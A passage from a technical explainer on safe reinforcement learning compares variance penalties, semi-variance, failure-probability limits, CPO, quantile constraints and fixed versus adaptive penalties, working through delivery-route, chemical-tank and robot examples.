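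These results support penalising answers that score unevenly across criteria. They have little bearing on rare catastrophes, because an answer that fails every criterion equally badly has zero variance. One dangerous answer in a thousand also doesn't change the variance term for the other 999. Montero and colleagues warn that the method can amplify the noise in an unreliable criterion.

### What a rare loss adds to the penalty

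For the variance of the return, the effect of a rare disaster is easy to calculate. Suppose a policy always earns the same amount, except that with probability p it loses L. The average loss is pL and the average squared loss is pL², so

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = pL^2 - (pL)^2 = p(1-p)L^2.$$

Compared with a policy that never suffers the loss, the penalised score is lower by

$$pL + \beta\,p(1-p)L^2 \;\approx\; p\,(L + \beta L^2) \quad \text{for small } p.$$

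For rare events, the penalty works almost exactly like raising the loss from L to L + βL². With L = 100 and β = 0.04, a crash counts as a loss of 500 points instead of 100. The penalty weighs large losses especially heavily, because a loss ten times as big adds a hundred times as much variance.

But a variance penalty does not cap the crash probability p. It lowers a policy's score for each percentage point of crash probability, and a high enough average return can make up for that deduction. The penalty also treats harmless fluctuations the same as disasters when they add the same variance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 points adds about 10 to the variance, and so does everyday noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. An agent that can remove only one of them gets about the same variance reduction either way.

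The penalty also shrinks again when failure becomes likely, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50% and falls to zero at p = 100%. If βL is greater than 1, the total deduction peaks at

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\beta L}.$$

With L = 100 and β = 0.04, the score is lowest at a crash probability of 62.5%, and above that, crashing more often improves it. On the fast route, which earns 20 without a crash, a certain crash scores −80 because it has no variance. This matches the score at a 25% crash probability and beats the score at every probability in between. Nobody would deploy a robot that crashes more than 62.5% of the time, but an untrained policy may well do so, and a small reduction in crashes would then lower its score.

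### The two routes at 5% and 3.5%

At p = 5%, the fast route's variance is p(1 − p) × 100² = 475, compared with 400 for the slow route. The fast route's average is 3 points higher, so the robot switches to the slow route once β exceeds 3/75 = 0.04.

At p = 3.5%, the fast route has a lower variance (337.75) and a higher average (16.5) than the slow route, so no value of β makes the robot choose the slow one. An operator who wants the crash probability below 3% can't achieve that by increasing β.

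| Crash probability on the fast route | Average | Variance | β at which the robot switches to the slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14 | 564 | above 0.012 |
| 5% | 15 | 475 | above 0.04 |
| 4.5% | 15.5 | 429.75 | above 0.12 |
| 4.2% | 15.8 | 402.36 | above 1.6 |
| 3.5% | 16.5 | 337.75 | none |

The two variances are equal at a crash probability of about 4.17%. Above 8%, the slow route has the higher average, so the robot chooses it without a penalty. The penalty can therefore improve the robot's choice only if the crash probability is between about 4.2% and 8%.

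A variance penalty can also make the choice worse. At a crash probability of 97%, the fast route has an average of −77 but a variance of only 291, because it almost always ends in a crash. A robot with β above 0.82 would therefore take that route.

### A failure that the return doesn't record

So far the loss has been part of the return, but designers often record it separately. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the example of a chemical plant whose return is its yield. They argue that it seems inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield if it could kill people.

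They instead define risk as the probability that an episode reaches an error state, which is any state the designer has marked as dangerous or undesirable. The agent receives a separate cost of 1 if it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, so the average total cost is the failure probability. It then maximises

$$\xi\,E[R] - P(\text{failure}),$$

where ξ is the weight on reward. Training starts at ξ = 0, where the agent cares only about safety. This shows whether any policy it can learn meets the failure limit. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, retraining each time, until the failure probability goes over the limit. The user sets the limit and never has to choose ξ.

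Geibel and Wysotzki tested the method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. Liquid flows into the tank at a random rate, and the agent controls the outflow over 16 time steps. The column works best with a steady outflow of 0.8, so the reward at each step is minus the squared distance between the outflow and 0.8. The liquid level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving that range counts as a failure and ends the episode.

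These aims conflict because a steady outflow can't respond to changes in the inflow. In Geibel and Wysotzki's example runs with failure limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, the outflow generally moves closer to 0.8 as the limit loosens. Results fluctuated from one ξ to the next, so among the values that met the limit, they picked the one with the best reward rather than the largest.

Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results for limits of 10% and 20% with a 2002 method by Li and colleagues, which solves the problem mathematically and assumes normally distributed inflows and a linear system. That method fixes the schedule of outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that does the same and another that reacts to the tank level. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training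 runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

| Controller | 20% failure limit | 10% failure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki, reacting to the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The reacting controller did best under both limits, but it also had information that a fixed schedule can't use. The learned fixed schedule was 15% better than the other fixed schedule at the 20% limit and 29% worse at the 10% limit. The main advantage of learning here is that it needs no assumptions about the inflows. In a harder version of the task, the agent also had to keep the concentrations of the two substances within bounds, and the inflow concentrations did not follow a normal distribution. The agent's lowest failure probability was 6.2%, so it could not have met a 5% limit.

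An agent with a variance penalty would often fail in the basic task. Holding the outflow at exactly 0.8 gives a reward of zero at every step, so the return is always zero. This is both the highest possible average and the lowest possible variance, so the policy maximises E[R] − βVar[R] for every β. With average inflows, however, the level would peak at 0.74, so a slightly wetter run would exceed the limit. The study's inflow distribution implies that the level would be too high after four steps in about 30% of runs, and too low after fourteen steps in about another 13%.

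Geibel and Wysotzki tested a 1999 algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch, which has a parameter that ranges from seeking good best-case returns to avoiding bad worst-case ones. The algorithm settled on the constant outflow, and changing the parameter made no real difference. Geibel and Wysotzki concluded that variance-based methods are also unsuitable for the tank. They argued this without testing a variance-penalised agent, but for this reward the argument is decisive.

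The tank study shows that a variance penalty can't prevent a harm that doesn't affect the return, not that variance penalties fail in every task with error states. If the designer subtracted points for a bad tank level, the constant outflow would have a variable return, and the penalty would act on the failures as the rare-loss formula describes.

### Throwing away reward after a good run

Even when the return includes the harm, a variance penalty discourages unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones, which can lead an agent to deliberately give up reward.

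Take an outcome with return w and probability q, and add a small bonus d to it. The average return rises by qd and the variance by about 2qd(w − μ), so the penalised score changes by about

$$qd\,\big[1 - 2\beta(w-\mu)\big].$$

This is negative once w is more than 1/(2β) above the average. At β = 0.04 that margin is 12.5 points, and the slow route's good trips are 20 points above its average, so a robot that could throw away points on those trips would raise its score by doing so. Cutting the good return from 32 to 17 lowers the average from 12 to 4.5 and the variance from 400 to 156.25, which raises the score from −4 to −1.75. This makes nobody safer, because the bad trips still return −8.

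Piribauer and colleagues prove that this is a general property of the objective in tasks that have non-negative rewards and eventually end. For every such task, they show how to compute a bound. Once an optimal policy has collected that much reward, it must *minimise* its expected future reward. If rewards can be both positive and negative, such a bound need not exist.

One of their examples amounts to a coin game. The agent earns a point for every head before the first tail, and can then take one bonus point or refuse it. With β = 1, an agent that always takes the bonus has an average of 2 and a variance of 2, so its score is zero. If it takes the bonus only when it has fewer than two points, it gives up a free point whenever the game has gone well. The average falls to 1.75 and the variance to about 1.19, so the score rises to 0.56, the highest for any cut-off.

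Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) argue in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* that penalizing variance is flawed because it can discourage an agent from collecting more reward when a run is already going well. They think a risk-averse agent should instead keep very bad outcomes rare. A practical learner may not fully show this behaviour, because it would have to know how much it has earned so far, and many policies respond only to the current state. Still, a fall in variance isn't evidence of fewer failures unless someone checks whether the low or the high end of the reward distribution has moved.

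The optimal policy is also very hard to compute. Piribauer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given penalised score is EXPTIME-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it for every task in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Their proof uses the fact that deciding whether some policy can make the total reward exactly T every time is already known to be this hard. They add a coin toss that gives a reward of T immediately on heads and otherwise starts the original task. If β is large enough, the score can reach T only if the total never varies, so a fast algorithm for the variance problem would also solve the known problem quickly.

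Using variance only to break ties is much easier. It takes polynomial time to find a policy with the lowest variance among those with the highest average return. But the robot would still take the fast route, because breaking ties never trades average return for safety.

### Counting only the bad surprises

An obvious repair is semi-variance, which Markowitz himself proposed in 1959. It averages the squared distance from the mean over outcomes below the mean, and counts all other outcomes as zero:

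$$\mathrm{SV}[R] = E\big[\max(E[R]-R,\,0)^2\big].$$

*Mean-Semivariance Policy Optimization via Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* compares a policy that earns rewards of 1, 1 and −2 with one that earns −1, −1 and 2. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 2, but the semi-variance is 4/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second, so only semi-variance distinguishes the policy with the occasional large loss.

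Ma and colleagues penalise the semi-variance of individual rewards, not of the whole return. They tested this on a noisy simulation of a two-legged robot. A fall lowered the reward by an extra 10 points, so it could affect the semi-variance. Agents with the penalty avoided unsafe states and took smaller steps as the penalty grew, while an agent without it risked falling to gain more reward.

Semi-variance also helps with the two delivery routes. The slow route's semi-variance is 200, half its variance, because its good trips no longer count. At a crash probability of 3.5%, the fast route's semi-variance is about 326, nearly as high as its variance. A semi-variance penalty with a weight above about 0.036 therefore selects the slow route, which no variance penalty could do at that probability. The fast route is still better on both measures when the crash probability is below about 2.1%, but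 with variance that threshold was 4.17%.

It doesn't cure the waste of reward, however. Good outcomes still affect semi-variance through the mean. If an agent earns more on a good run, the average rises, every bad run is then further below it, and the semi-variance goes up. A small bonus d on an above-average outcome with probability q changes the score by about

$$qd\,\big[1 - 2\beta\,E[\max(\mu-R,\,0)]\big].$$

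The last term, the average shortfall below the mean, is 10 points on the slow route. If β is above 0.05, the robot would again do better by discarding points on good trips. Baier and colleagues prove that, for any positive weight, the optimal policy in some tasks has to minimise further reward after a good run.

Unlike a variance penalty, a semi-variance penalty can make the best policy random. In another of their examples, the agent can take a certain 40 points or toss a coin for 0 or 100, and the penalty weight is 0.01. The best policy randomly chooses the coin toss in about 21% of runs.

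Mean absolute deviation, E|R − μ|, does better on this point because it doesn't square the distances. The same bonus now changes the score by about

$$qd\,\big[1 - 2\lambda\,P(R<\mu)\big],$$

where λ is the penalty weight. A probability can't exceed 1, so the change is never negative if λ is at most 1/2. Baier and colleagues prove that, up to this weight, there is always an optimal policy that goes on maximising reward once it has collected as much as the highest achievable average. For any weight above 1/2, they give a task in which the best policy has to minimise the reward it still expects, however much it has already collected.

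But this makes the penalty much weaker against rare catastrophes. A loss of L with probability p has a mean absolute deviation of 2p(1 − p)L. At the largest safe weight, λ = 1/2, the penalty adds p(1 − p)L to an average loss of pL, so the catastrophe counts at most twice. A variance penalty with β = 0.04 makes the robot's 100-point crash count five times. At p = 5%, the fast route has a lower mean absolute deviation than the slow one (9.5 against 20) and a higher average, so no weight would make the robot avoid the fast route.

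Baier and colleagues' other proposal uses a fixed threshold t in place of the mean:

$$E[R] - \lambda\,E[\max(t-R,\,0)].$$

The threshold doesn't move when good runs get better, so an extra point on a run above t is always worth a full point. In tasks with non-negative rewards, there is therefore always an optimal policy that maximises further reward once its total has passed t, whatever the weight. This table compares the four measures on the two routes, with t = −10 for the threshold:

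| Quantity penalised | Fast route, p = 5% | Fast route, p = 3.5% | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 475 | 337.75 | 400 |
| Semi-variance | 451.25 | 325.9 | 200 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 9.5 | 6.8 | 20 |
| Average shortfall below −10 | 3.5 | 2.45 | 0 |

The threshold penalty selects the slow route once λ exceeds about 0.86 at p = 5%, or about 1.84 at p = 3.5%. The result depends on choosing t sensibly. At t = 0, the slow route's ordinary bad trips would count as shortfalls, and its average shortfall of 4 would be as large as the fast route's at p = 5%.

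The threshold version is also practical to compute, as long as t isn't too large. The algorithm tracks the reward collected so far until it reaches t, then stops counting. Baier and colleagues computed the optimum in about 40 minutes for a model with about 18 million states and a threshold of 13. They measured only computing time and left it to later work to check whether the resulting policies behave sensibly.

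Their method also works for other penalties on returns below the threshold t, including a fixed penalty c for each such run. The objective is then E[R] − c P(R < t), which penalises the probability of failure rather than the spread of returns.

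## How does an explicit limit on failure probability work?

Most constrained reinforcement learning algorithms keep an average cost below a budget. A failure limit applies to a probability, but with the right choice of cost, the average cost equals that probability.

### A cost of 1 for failing

Suppose the agent pays a cost of 1 the first time it fails in an episode, and nothing otherwise. The cost return C is then 1 in episodes with a failure and 0 in all others, so

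$$E[C] = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p.$$

If the cost is 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise, limiting the average cost to 0.05 limits the probability of failure to 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki used this cost for a tank controller in 2005. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define safety for a humanoid robot and a drone.

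For the average cost per episode to equal the failure probability, the agent must incur a cost of 1 the first time it fails and none after that. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends in a forbidden zone, its average cost is the average number of unsafe steps, which can be much larger than the failure probability. Ending the episode at the first failure prevents this. The cost must also be undiscounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total cost, so a limit of 0.05 would allow a policy that fails at that step in 37% of its episodes.

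Sometimes a failure is a total that grows too large rather than a single event. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a budget of damage for each episode and adds the remaining budget to the state. The failure signal stays 0 until the agent takes damage with no budget left, when it becomes 1. In one example, going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a budget of three units, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. A policy based only on the agent's location can't take into account how many times the agent has gone left, so its only certain way to stay within the budget is to go right immediately.

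The agent can learn from the failure cost with the same gradient formula that applies to any function of an episode. If F is 1 when the episode contains a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\nabla p = E[F\,\omega],$$

where ω is again the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, blame the field's preference for average costs on the lack of such a formula, which they had supplied in earlier work. But the formula doesn't solve the practical problem that F is zero in nearly every episode of a fairly safe policy. When Mestres and colleagues tried this cost on their robots, learning tended to stall, and they switched to a cost that the agent receives at every step.

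### What an ordinary cost budget allows

With any other cost, a budget on the average is a much weaker guide to how often a policy fails. Two policies can both average 5 if one incurs a cost of 5 in every episode and the other incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 20 and none in the rest. If failure means a total above 25, the first policy never fails and the second fails 5% of the time. If failure means a total above 4, the first policy always fails. Chen and colleagues also object that a cost budget can allow a safety violation in every episode, as long as the violations are small enough on average.

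The average does put some limit on the probability. Costs can't be negative, so if more than 5% of episodes cost 100 or more, the average must be above 5. In general,

$$P(C \ge k) \le \frac{E[C]}{k},$$

which is called Markov's inequality. To guarantee in this way that at most 5% of episodes reach a cost of 25, the designer would have to set the budget at 1.25. Most policies that meet the failure limit would break that budget.

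When the budget for average cost equals the failure threshold, failures can be common. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on three simulated navigation tasks with an average-cost budget of 15. The average stayed close to 15, but about 35% of episodes cost more than that.

### Splitting the limit across time steps

A cost at every step gives the agent more to learn from than a single cost for failing, and a simple inequality connects it to the failure limit. Suppose an episode has T + 1 steps, numbered 0 to T, and let U_t be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode with a failure has at least one unsafe step, so the failure probability can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps:

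$$p \;\le\; E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} U_t\Big] \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} P(U_t = 1).$$

This is the union bound. If each step is unsafe with probability at most ε/(T + 1), these probabilities sum to at most ε, so p is also at most ε. For an episode of 500 steps and a 5% limit, each step's probability of being unsafe can be at most 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound to replace the chance constraint with an expected-cost constraint. The new constraint limits only the average risk over all steps, so the agent can take more risk at some moments than at others. The division by T + 1 is essential because, without it, a robot allowed to be unsafe 5% of the time could spend 25 of its 500 steps in danger in every episode, and so fail every time.

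The converted limit can be far stricter than necessary because it counts the same failure many times. Suppose a robot that stumbles stays below its minimum height for 50 steps. Once converted, a 5% limit allows an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, so the robot can stumble in only 0.1% of episodes. If the best possible policy stumbles in 1% of episodes, it meets the original limit, but no policy meets the converted one. If the episode instead ends at the first unsafe step, each failure counts only once, and the average number of unsafe steps equals the probability of failure.

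Chen and colleagues calculate how much return this extra strictness can cost. The loss is at most

$$\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where λ is the rate at which the best achievable return rises as the limit on unsafe time is relaxed. If one extra percentage point of unsafe time would be worth 0.4 points of return, λ is 40, and the loss at ε = 5% is at most about 2 points. The result assumes that the agent can represent every possible policy. It also gives little comfort in tasks where safety is difficult, because λ is large there.

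### How discounting weakens the guarantee

The union bound weights all steps equally, but most learning algorithms discount later ones. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the end of a 500-step episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

Paternain and colleagues compensate by choosing a time T₀ and requiring

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(U_t = 1) \le \gamma^{T_0}\varepsilon.$$

Every step up to T₀ has a weight of at least γ^T₀, so the undiscounted sum up to that point is at most ε. For T₀ = 500 and a 5% limit, the right-hand side of the constraint is 0.00033. There is no guarantee after T₀. For example, a policy that is certain to be unsafe at step 800 and safe at every other step would satisfy this constraint.

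Mestres and colleagues instead keep the allowance of ε/(T + 1) per step and calculate how much the discount loosens the result. They prove that the failure probability is at most

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{-t}.$$

The humanoid takes 500 steps per episode with γ = 0.99, which makes the multiplier about 30. A 10% limit therefore guarantees only that the failure probability is below 300%. The drone takes 1,000 steps, which makes its multiplier about 2,300. Neither limit guarantees anything in practice, although the actual policies may be much safer than these bounds suggest. Dividing the limit by the multiplier would restore the guarantee but make the constraint much stricter.

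### Updating a policy under a constraint

Once the limit is expressed as an average cost, the agent needs a way to improve its return without exceeding that limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm, CPO, that accounts for the constraint at every update. The agent has data only from its current policy, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that these data can't give the exact return or cost of a different policy. CPO therefore predicts both with a local model.

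The model uses each action's reward advantage and cost advantage, which are the extra return and extra cost the action brings compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state. From these, CPO predicts how changing the action probabilities would affect the average return and cost. The prediction assumes that the agent will keep visiting the same states, so it is accurate only for small changes. CPO therefore caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ.

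For small steps, the update solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \rho.$$

Here Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, g and b are the gradients of the average return and cost, and c is the current average cost minus the budget. The matrix H translates a change in parameters into KL divergence, and ρ is the cap.

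Suppose a robot's policy has two settings, speed and smoothness of steering, and the robot fails in 4% of episodes, where the limit is 5%. Raising speed by one unit adds 3 points of return and raises the failure probability by 2 percentage points. Raising smoothness by one unit adds 1 point of return and lowers the failure probability by 1 percentage point. The cap allows any change of x units in speed and y units in smoothness with x² + y² ≤ 1.

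Without the failure limit, the best change is about (0.95, 0.32), which adds 3.16 points of return but raises the failure probability to 5.6%. CPO instead chooses (0.8, 0.6), which adds 3 points of return and brings the failure probability to exactly 5%. The agent gives up only 0.16 points of return because it can make up for some of the extra speed with smoother steering.

Now suppose the robot fails in 8% of episodes. The safest change within the cap lowers this by only 2.24 percentage points, to about 5.8%, so no allowed update meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the failure probability as fast as possible. In this example, the step also lowers the return by 2.24 points. From 5.8%, an allowed update can meet the limit, so the next update can consider reward again.

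After either kind of step, CPO checks the proposed policy against its sampled estimates and shortens the step if the constraint doesn't hold. Achiam and colleagues explain that CPO's ordinary update can still repair a small violation, as in the robot's case at 5.8%. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) less precisely describes that update as infeasible whenever the current policy is over the limit. Its method avoids a separate recovery step by projecting the policy back onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint.

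Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, with a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. To make this cost less sparse, they added a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. The average cost settled close to its limit in every task. But CPO controls only the average of the cost it receives, so in Tetteh and Fleming's tests it could meet a budget on average and still have very high-cost episodes. To limit the failure probability, the designer has to give CPO the failure cost or the stricter step-by-step version.

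### Humanoid and aerial robots in 2026

Mestres and colleagues applied the step-by-step limit to four tasks. Three used Unitree's G1 humanoid robot, and the fourth used a small Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved randomly while others moved towards it. Every episode lasted ten seconds.

| Task | Unsafe if | Failure limit | Allowance per step | Simulated training steps |
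|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body below 0.67 m, tilting too far, or centre of pressure outside the area supported by the feet | 10% | 0.02% | 520 million |
| Squatting | Body below 0.4 m | 10% | 0.02% | 590 million |
| Crawling | Body or head above 0.2 m | 10% | 0.02% | 790 million |
| Drone flight | Within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the arena's edge | 5% | 0.005% | 790 million |

An unsafe step has a cost close to 1. A safe step earns a tiny credit that grows with the robot's distance from the boundary of the safe region, so the agent has a reason to stay away from the boundary even when every step is safe.

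Each update starts with an ordinary step of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that ignores the constraint. If the step satisfies a safety condition, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes the closest step that does. While the policy is within the limit, the condition lets the cost rise by only a fraction of the remaining margin at each update, whereas CPO can reach the limit in one update. When the policy is over the limit, the condition requires the cost to fall. If no step satisfies the condition, the agent takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

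Mestres and colleagues trained each policy five times. The constrained policies learned all three humanoid motions with far fewer violations than plain PPO, and the walking policy eventually earned a similar reward. On the squatting task, their method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty weight during training, and it earned nearly the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method, but only with a well-chosen weight. On the drone task, their method kept violations low throughout training, while PPO with safety penalties was riskier.

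The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. To prepare the policies, Mestres and colleagues had randomly varied conditions in the simulator, such as friction and sensor errors for the humanoid, and drag and command delays for the drone. The real drone avoided obstacles moving toward it and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations are good evidence that the policies work outside the simulator. But the paper reports violation rates only as training curves and doesn't give the number of hardware trials, so the demonstrations don't establish that the real drone failed in less than 5% of flights.

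### Limiting a quantile of the cost

When failure means a total cost above a threshold d, there is another way to write the limit. At most a fraction ε of episodes cost more than d exactly when the (1 − ε) quantile of the cost is no higher than d:

$$P(C > d) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d.$$

This quantile is the value-at-risk at level ε. In a sample of 100 episodes sorted by cost, the 95% quantile is the 95th value. If that value is below the threshold, at most five episodes exceed the threshold.

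Jung and colleagues give the example of a car that can take two paths to its goal. The first has a lower average cost but a long tail of high-cost trips. The second has a higher average cost but rarely reaches the catastrophic level, a cost of 10. Suppose, for example, that the first path has a cost of 2 on 90% of trips and 20 on the other 10%, while the second always has a cost between 4 and 8. The first path's average is 3.8, but its 95% quantile is 20. The first path therefore does better under a limit on the average, but a limit of 10 on the 95% quantile rules it out.

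A quantile isn't an average, so the usual gradient formula doesn't apply to it. Jung and colleagues get around this by adding an artificial cost to each step, chosen so that the average total approximates the quantile. Steps that are likely to lead to a total near the quantile get more weight. To calculate the extra cost, a neural network predicts several quantiles, and the method fits the upper tail with a Weibull distribution,

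$$P(C > x) = e^{-(x/b)^a},$$

where a and b are learned numbers that control how quickly the tail shrinks. In a normal distribution, that rate is fixed.

They tested the method on the same three navigation tasks, with a threshold of 15, failure limits of 10% and 20%, and ten training runs per setting. The share of episodes above the threshold settled near the chosen limit in all three tasks. A competing method limited the CVaR instead. That limit should be stricter, because the average of the worst outcomes can't be lower than the quantile. But the method assumed normally distributed costs, and it exceeded the failure limit in the two tasks with random goals.

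### The tilted-quantile method

Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop both the artificial cost and the Weibull distribution. Their method takes the quantile directly from each batch of episodes and smooths it over time. The gradient of the quantile is

$$\nabla q = -\frac{\nabla P(C \le x)\big|_{x=q}}{f(q)},$$

where f is the probability density of the cost. The density is hard to estimate, but it is always positive, so it affects only the length of the gradient and not its direction. Li and colleagues leave it out. To lower the quantile, the agent then only has to make totals above q less likely. (The printed update has a sign error. It subtracts the penalty from episodes *below* the quantile, which would push costs up.)

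Because q moves with the policy, the method always selects the highest-cost 5% or 10% of episodes. This gives the agent something to learn from even early in training, when nearly every episode may exceed the threshold.

The "tilt" is in how the penalty weight on the quantile adjusts. The weight changes in proportion to q − d, the quantile minus the threshold, so it rises when the quantile is too high and falls when it is too low. With a threshold of 15, an early quantile of 60 raises the weight in proportion to 45, but even a perfectly safe policy, with a quantile of zero, lowers it only in proportion to 15. The weight therefore rises quickly early in training and falls slowly afterward, which keeps the agent too cautious until it comes down. Li and colleagues correct this by adjusting the two speeds according to how often the quantile has recently been below the threshold. At the start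 of training, when the quantile is always too high, the weight rises at roughly a tenth of the speed at which it would fall.

The table compares the two quantile methods on versions of the three tasks, with five training runs per setting. Failures are episodes with a cost above 15.

| Task | Failure limit | Jung and colleagues: return | Failures | Li and colleagues: return | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
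| Fixed obstacles, alternating goals | 10% | 8.6 | 8% | 16.1 | 11% |
| Fixed obstacles, alternating goals | 5% | 2.1 | 3% | 14.2 | 5% |
| Random goals | 10% | 10.0 | 9% | 14.4 | 10% |
| Random goals | 5% | 3.5 | 3% | 12.5 | 6% |
| Random goals, moving obstacles | 10% | 0.33 | 8% | 0.77 | 10% |
| Random goals, moving obstacles | 5% | −1.43 | 6% | −0.66 | 7% |

The newer method earned more in every setting. Li and colleagues write that it "fully meets safety requirements", but it exceeded the failure limit by 1 or 2 percentage points in three of the six settings, while the older method exceeded it in one. So some of the newer method's extra return came from taking more risk, though probably not most of it. On the first task with a 5% limit, the newer method without the tilt failed 4% of the time and still earned 10.3, about five times as much as the older method. The tilt mattered more on the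 second task, where it raised the return from 5.3 to 12.5 and the failure rate from 5% to 6%.

### What is guaranteed, and when

The union bound applies at any stage of training, but only to a policy whose true failure probabilities satisfy the limit at each step. It doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find such a policy, or that one can tell from a sample of episodes whether it has.

Some methods aim to keep every policy within the limit during training. Achiam and colleagues derive an ideal update that does this, provided that the first policy is safe and the agent knows all the averages exactly. The update penalises any change to the policy so heavily that learning would be very slow. CPO replaces the penalty with the cap ρ, and the guarantee becomes weaker:

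$$E[C] \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A.$$

Here C is the discounted cost return, and A is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 1,400 times A. For a budget of 0.05, this bound is useless unless A is tiny. The theory therefore doesn't explain CPO's good results in its own experiments.

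Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts within the limit exceeds it by no more than a margin during training. The margin depends on errors in the agent's estimates. Using more episodes per update reduces random error but not systematic bias. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks towards the same margin, though the guaranteed rate can be very slow. With the settings for the squatting task, the proof guarantees a reduction of only about 6% over the full run of about 6,000 updates. The experiments also used fewer episodes than the proof requires, and their estimates had an unknown bias.

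Methods that adjust a penalty weight as they learn generally offer a guarantee only once they converge. Castellano and colleagues warn that the number of violations before then may be unbounded. The quantile methods belong to this group, and their proofs need further assumptions. Jung and colleagues assume that each action has a fully predictable result, which isn't true of their tasks with random goals. Li and colleagues assume that the objective has a single peak as a function of the policy's parameters, which is rarely true when the policy is a neural network.

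Even a guarantee that every policy during training meets the limit would allow many failures. The squatting robot trained for 590 million steps, equivalent to about 1.2 million full episodes. If every policy had failed in exactly 10% of its episodes, all of them would have met the limit, and the robot would have failed about 118,000 times.

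## Can a large enough penalty replace a limit?

A designer can discourage failure without setting a limit by subtracting a fixed number of points, M, from every episode that contains one. The agent then maximises

$$E[R] - M\,p.$$

A variance penalty penalises failure only implicitly and also penalises harmless fluctuations. The penalty considered here applies only to failures, and the total deduction keeps growing as the failure probability p rises.

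The fast delivery route averages 20 − 100p, and the slow one averages 12 with no crashes. The robot switches to the slow route once the penalty M exceeds 8/p − 100. This threshold is 60 at p = 5%, about 129 at p = 3.5% and 700 at p = 1%. To be sure that the robot takes the slow route, the designer has to know p, and can't learn it from a few crash-free trips.

The designer could also choose M to imitate a limit. With M = 129, the robot rejects the fast route whenever p is above about 3.5%. But this works only for these rewards. If roadworks cut the slow route's average from 12 to 8, the same penalty would let the robot accept a crash probability of up to 5.2%, while an explicit limit would stay at 3.5%.

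### Finding the weight by trial and error

In most tasks, designers don't know the rewards of the best policies in advance, so they try several penalty weights and retrain each time. Small changes in the weight can greatly affect the result. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. It earned high rewards with a weight of 1 but committed a very large number of safety violations. Raising the weight to 5 prevented the violations, but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

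Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, report a similar problem outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They also tried a weight that adjusts itself during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and reached the target with 15 of them. Accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

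They also argue that limits are better for accountability, because raising a failure-probability limit from 3.5% to 5% openly relaxes a safety requirement, while lowering a penalty weight can relax it just as much but looks like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may suit a preference with no clear threshold.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method keeps the limit and lets the algorithm search for the weight. It combines the return and the limit in one expression,

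$$E[R] - \lambda\,(p-\varepsilon),$$

where the adjustable weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its failure probability, p.
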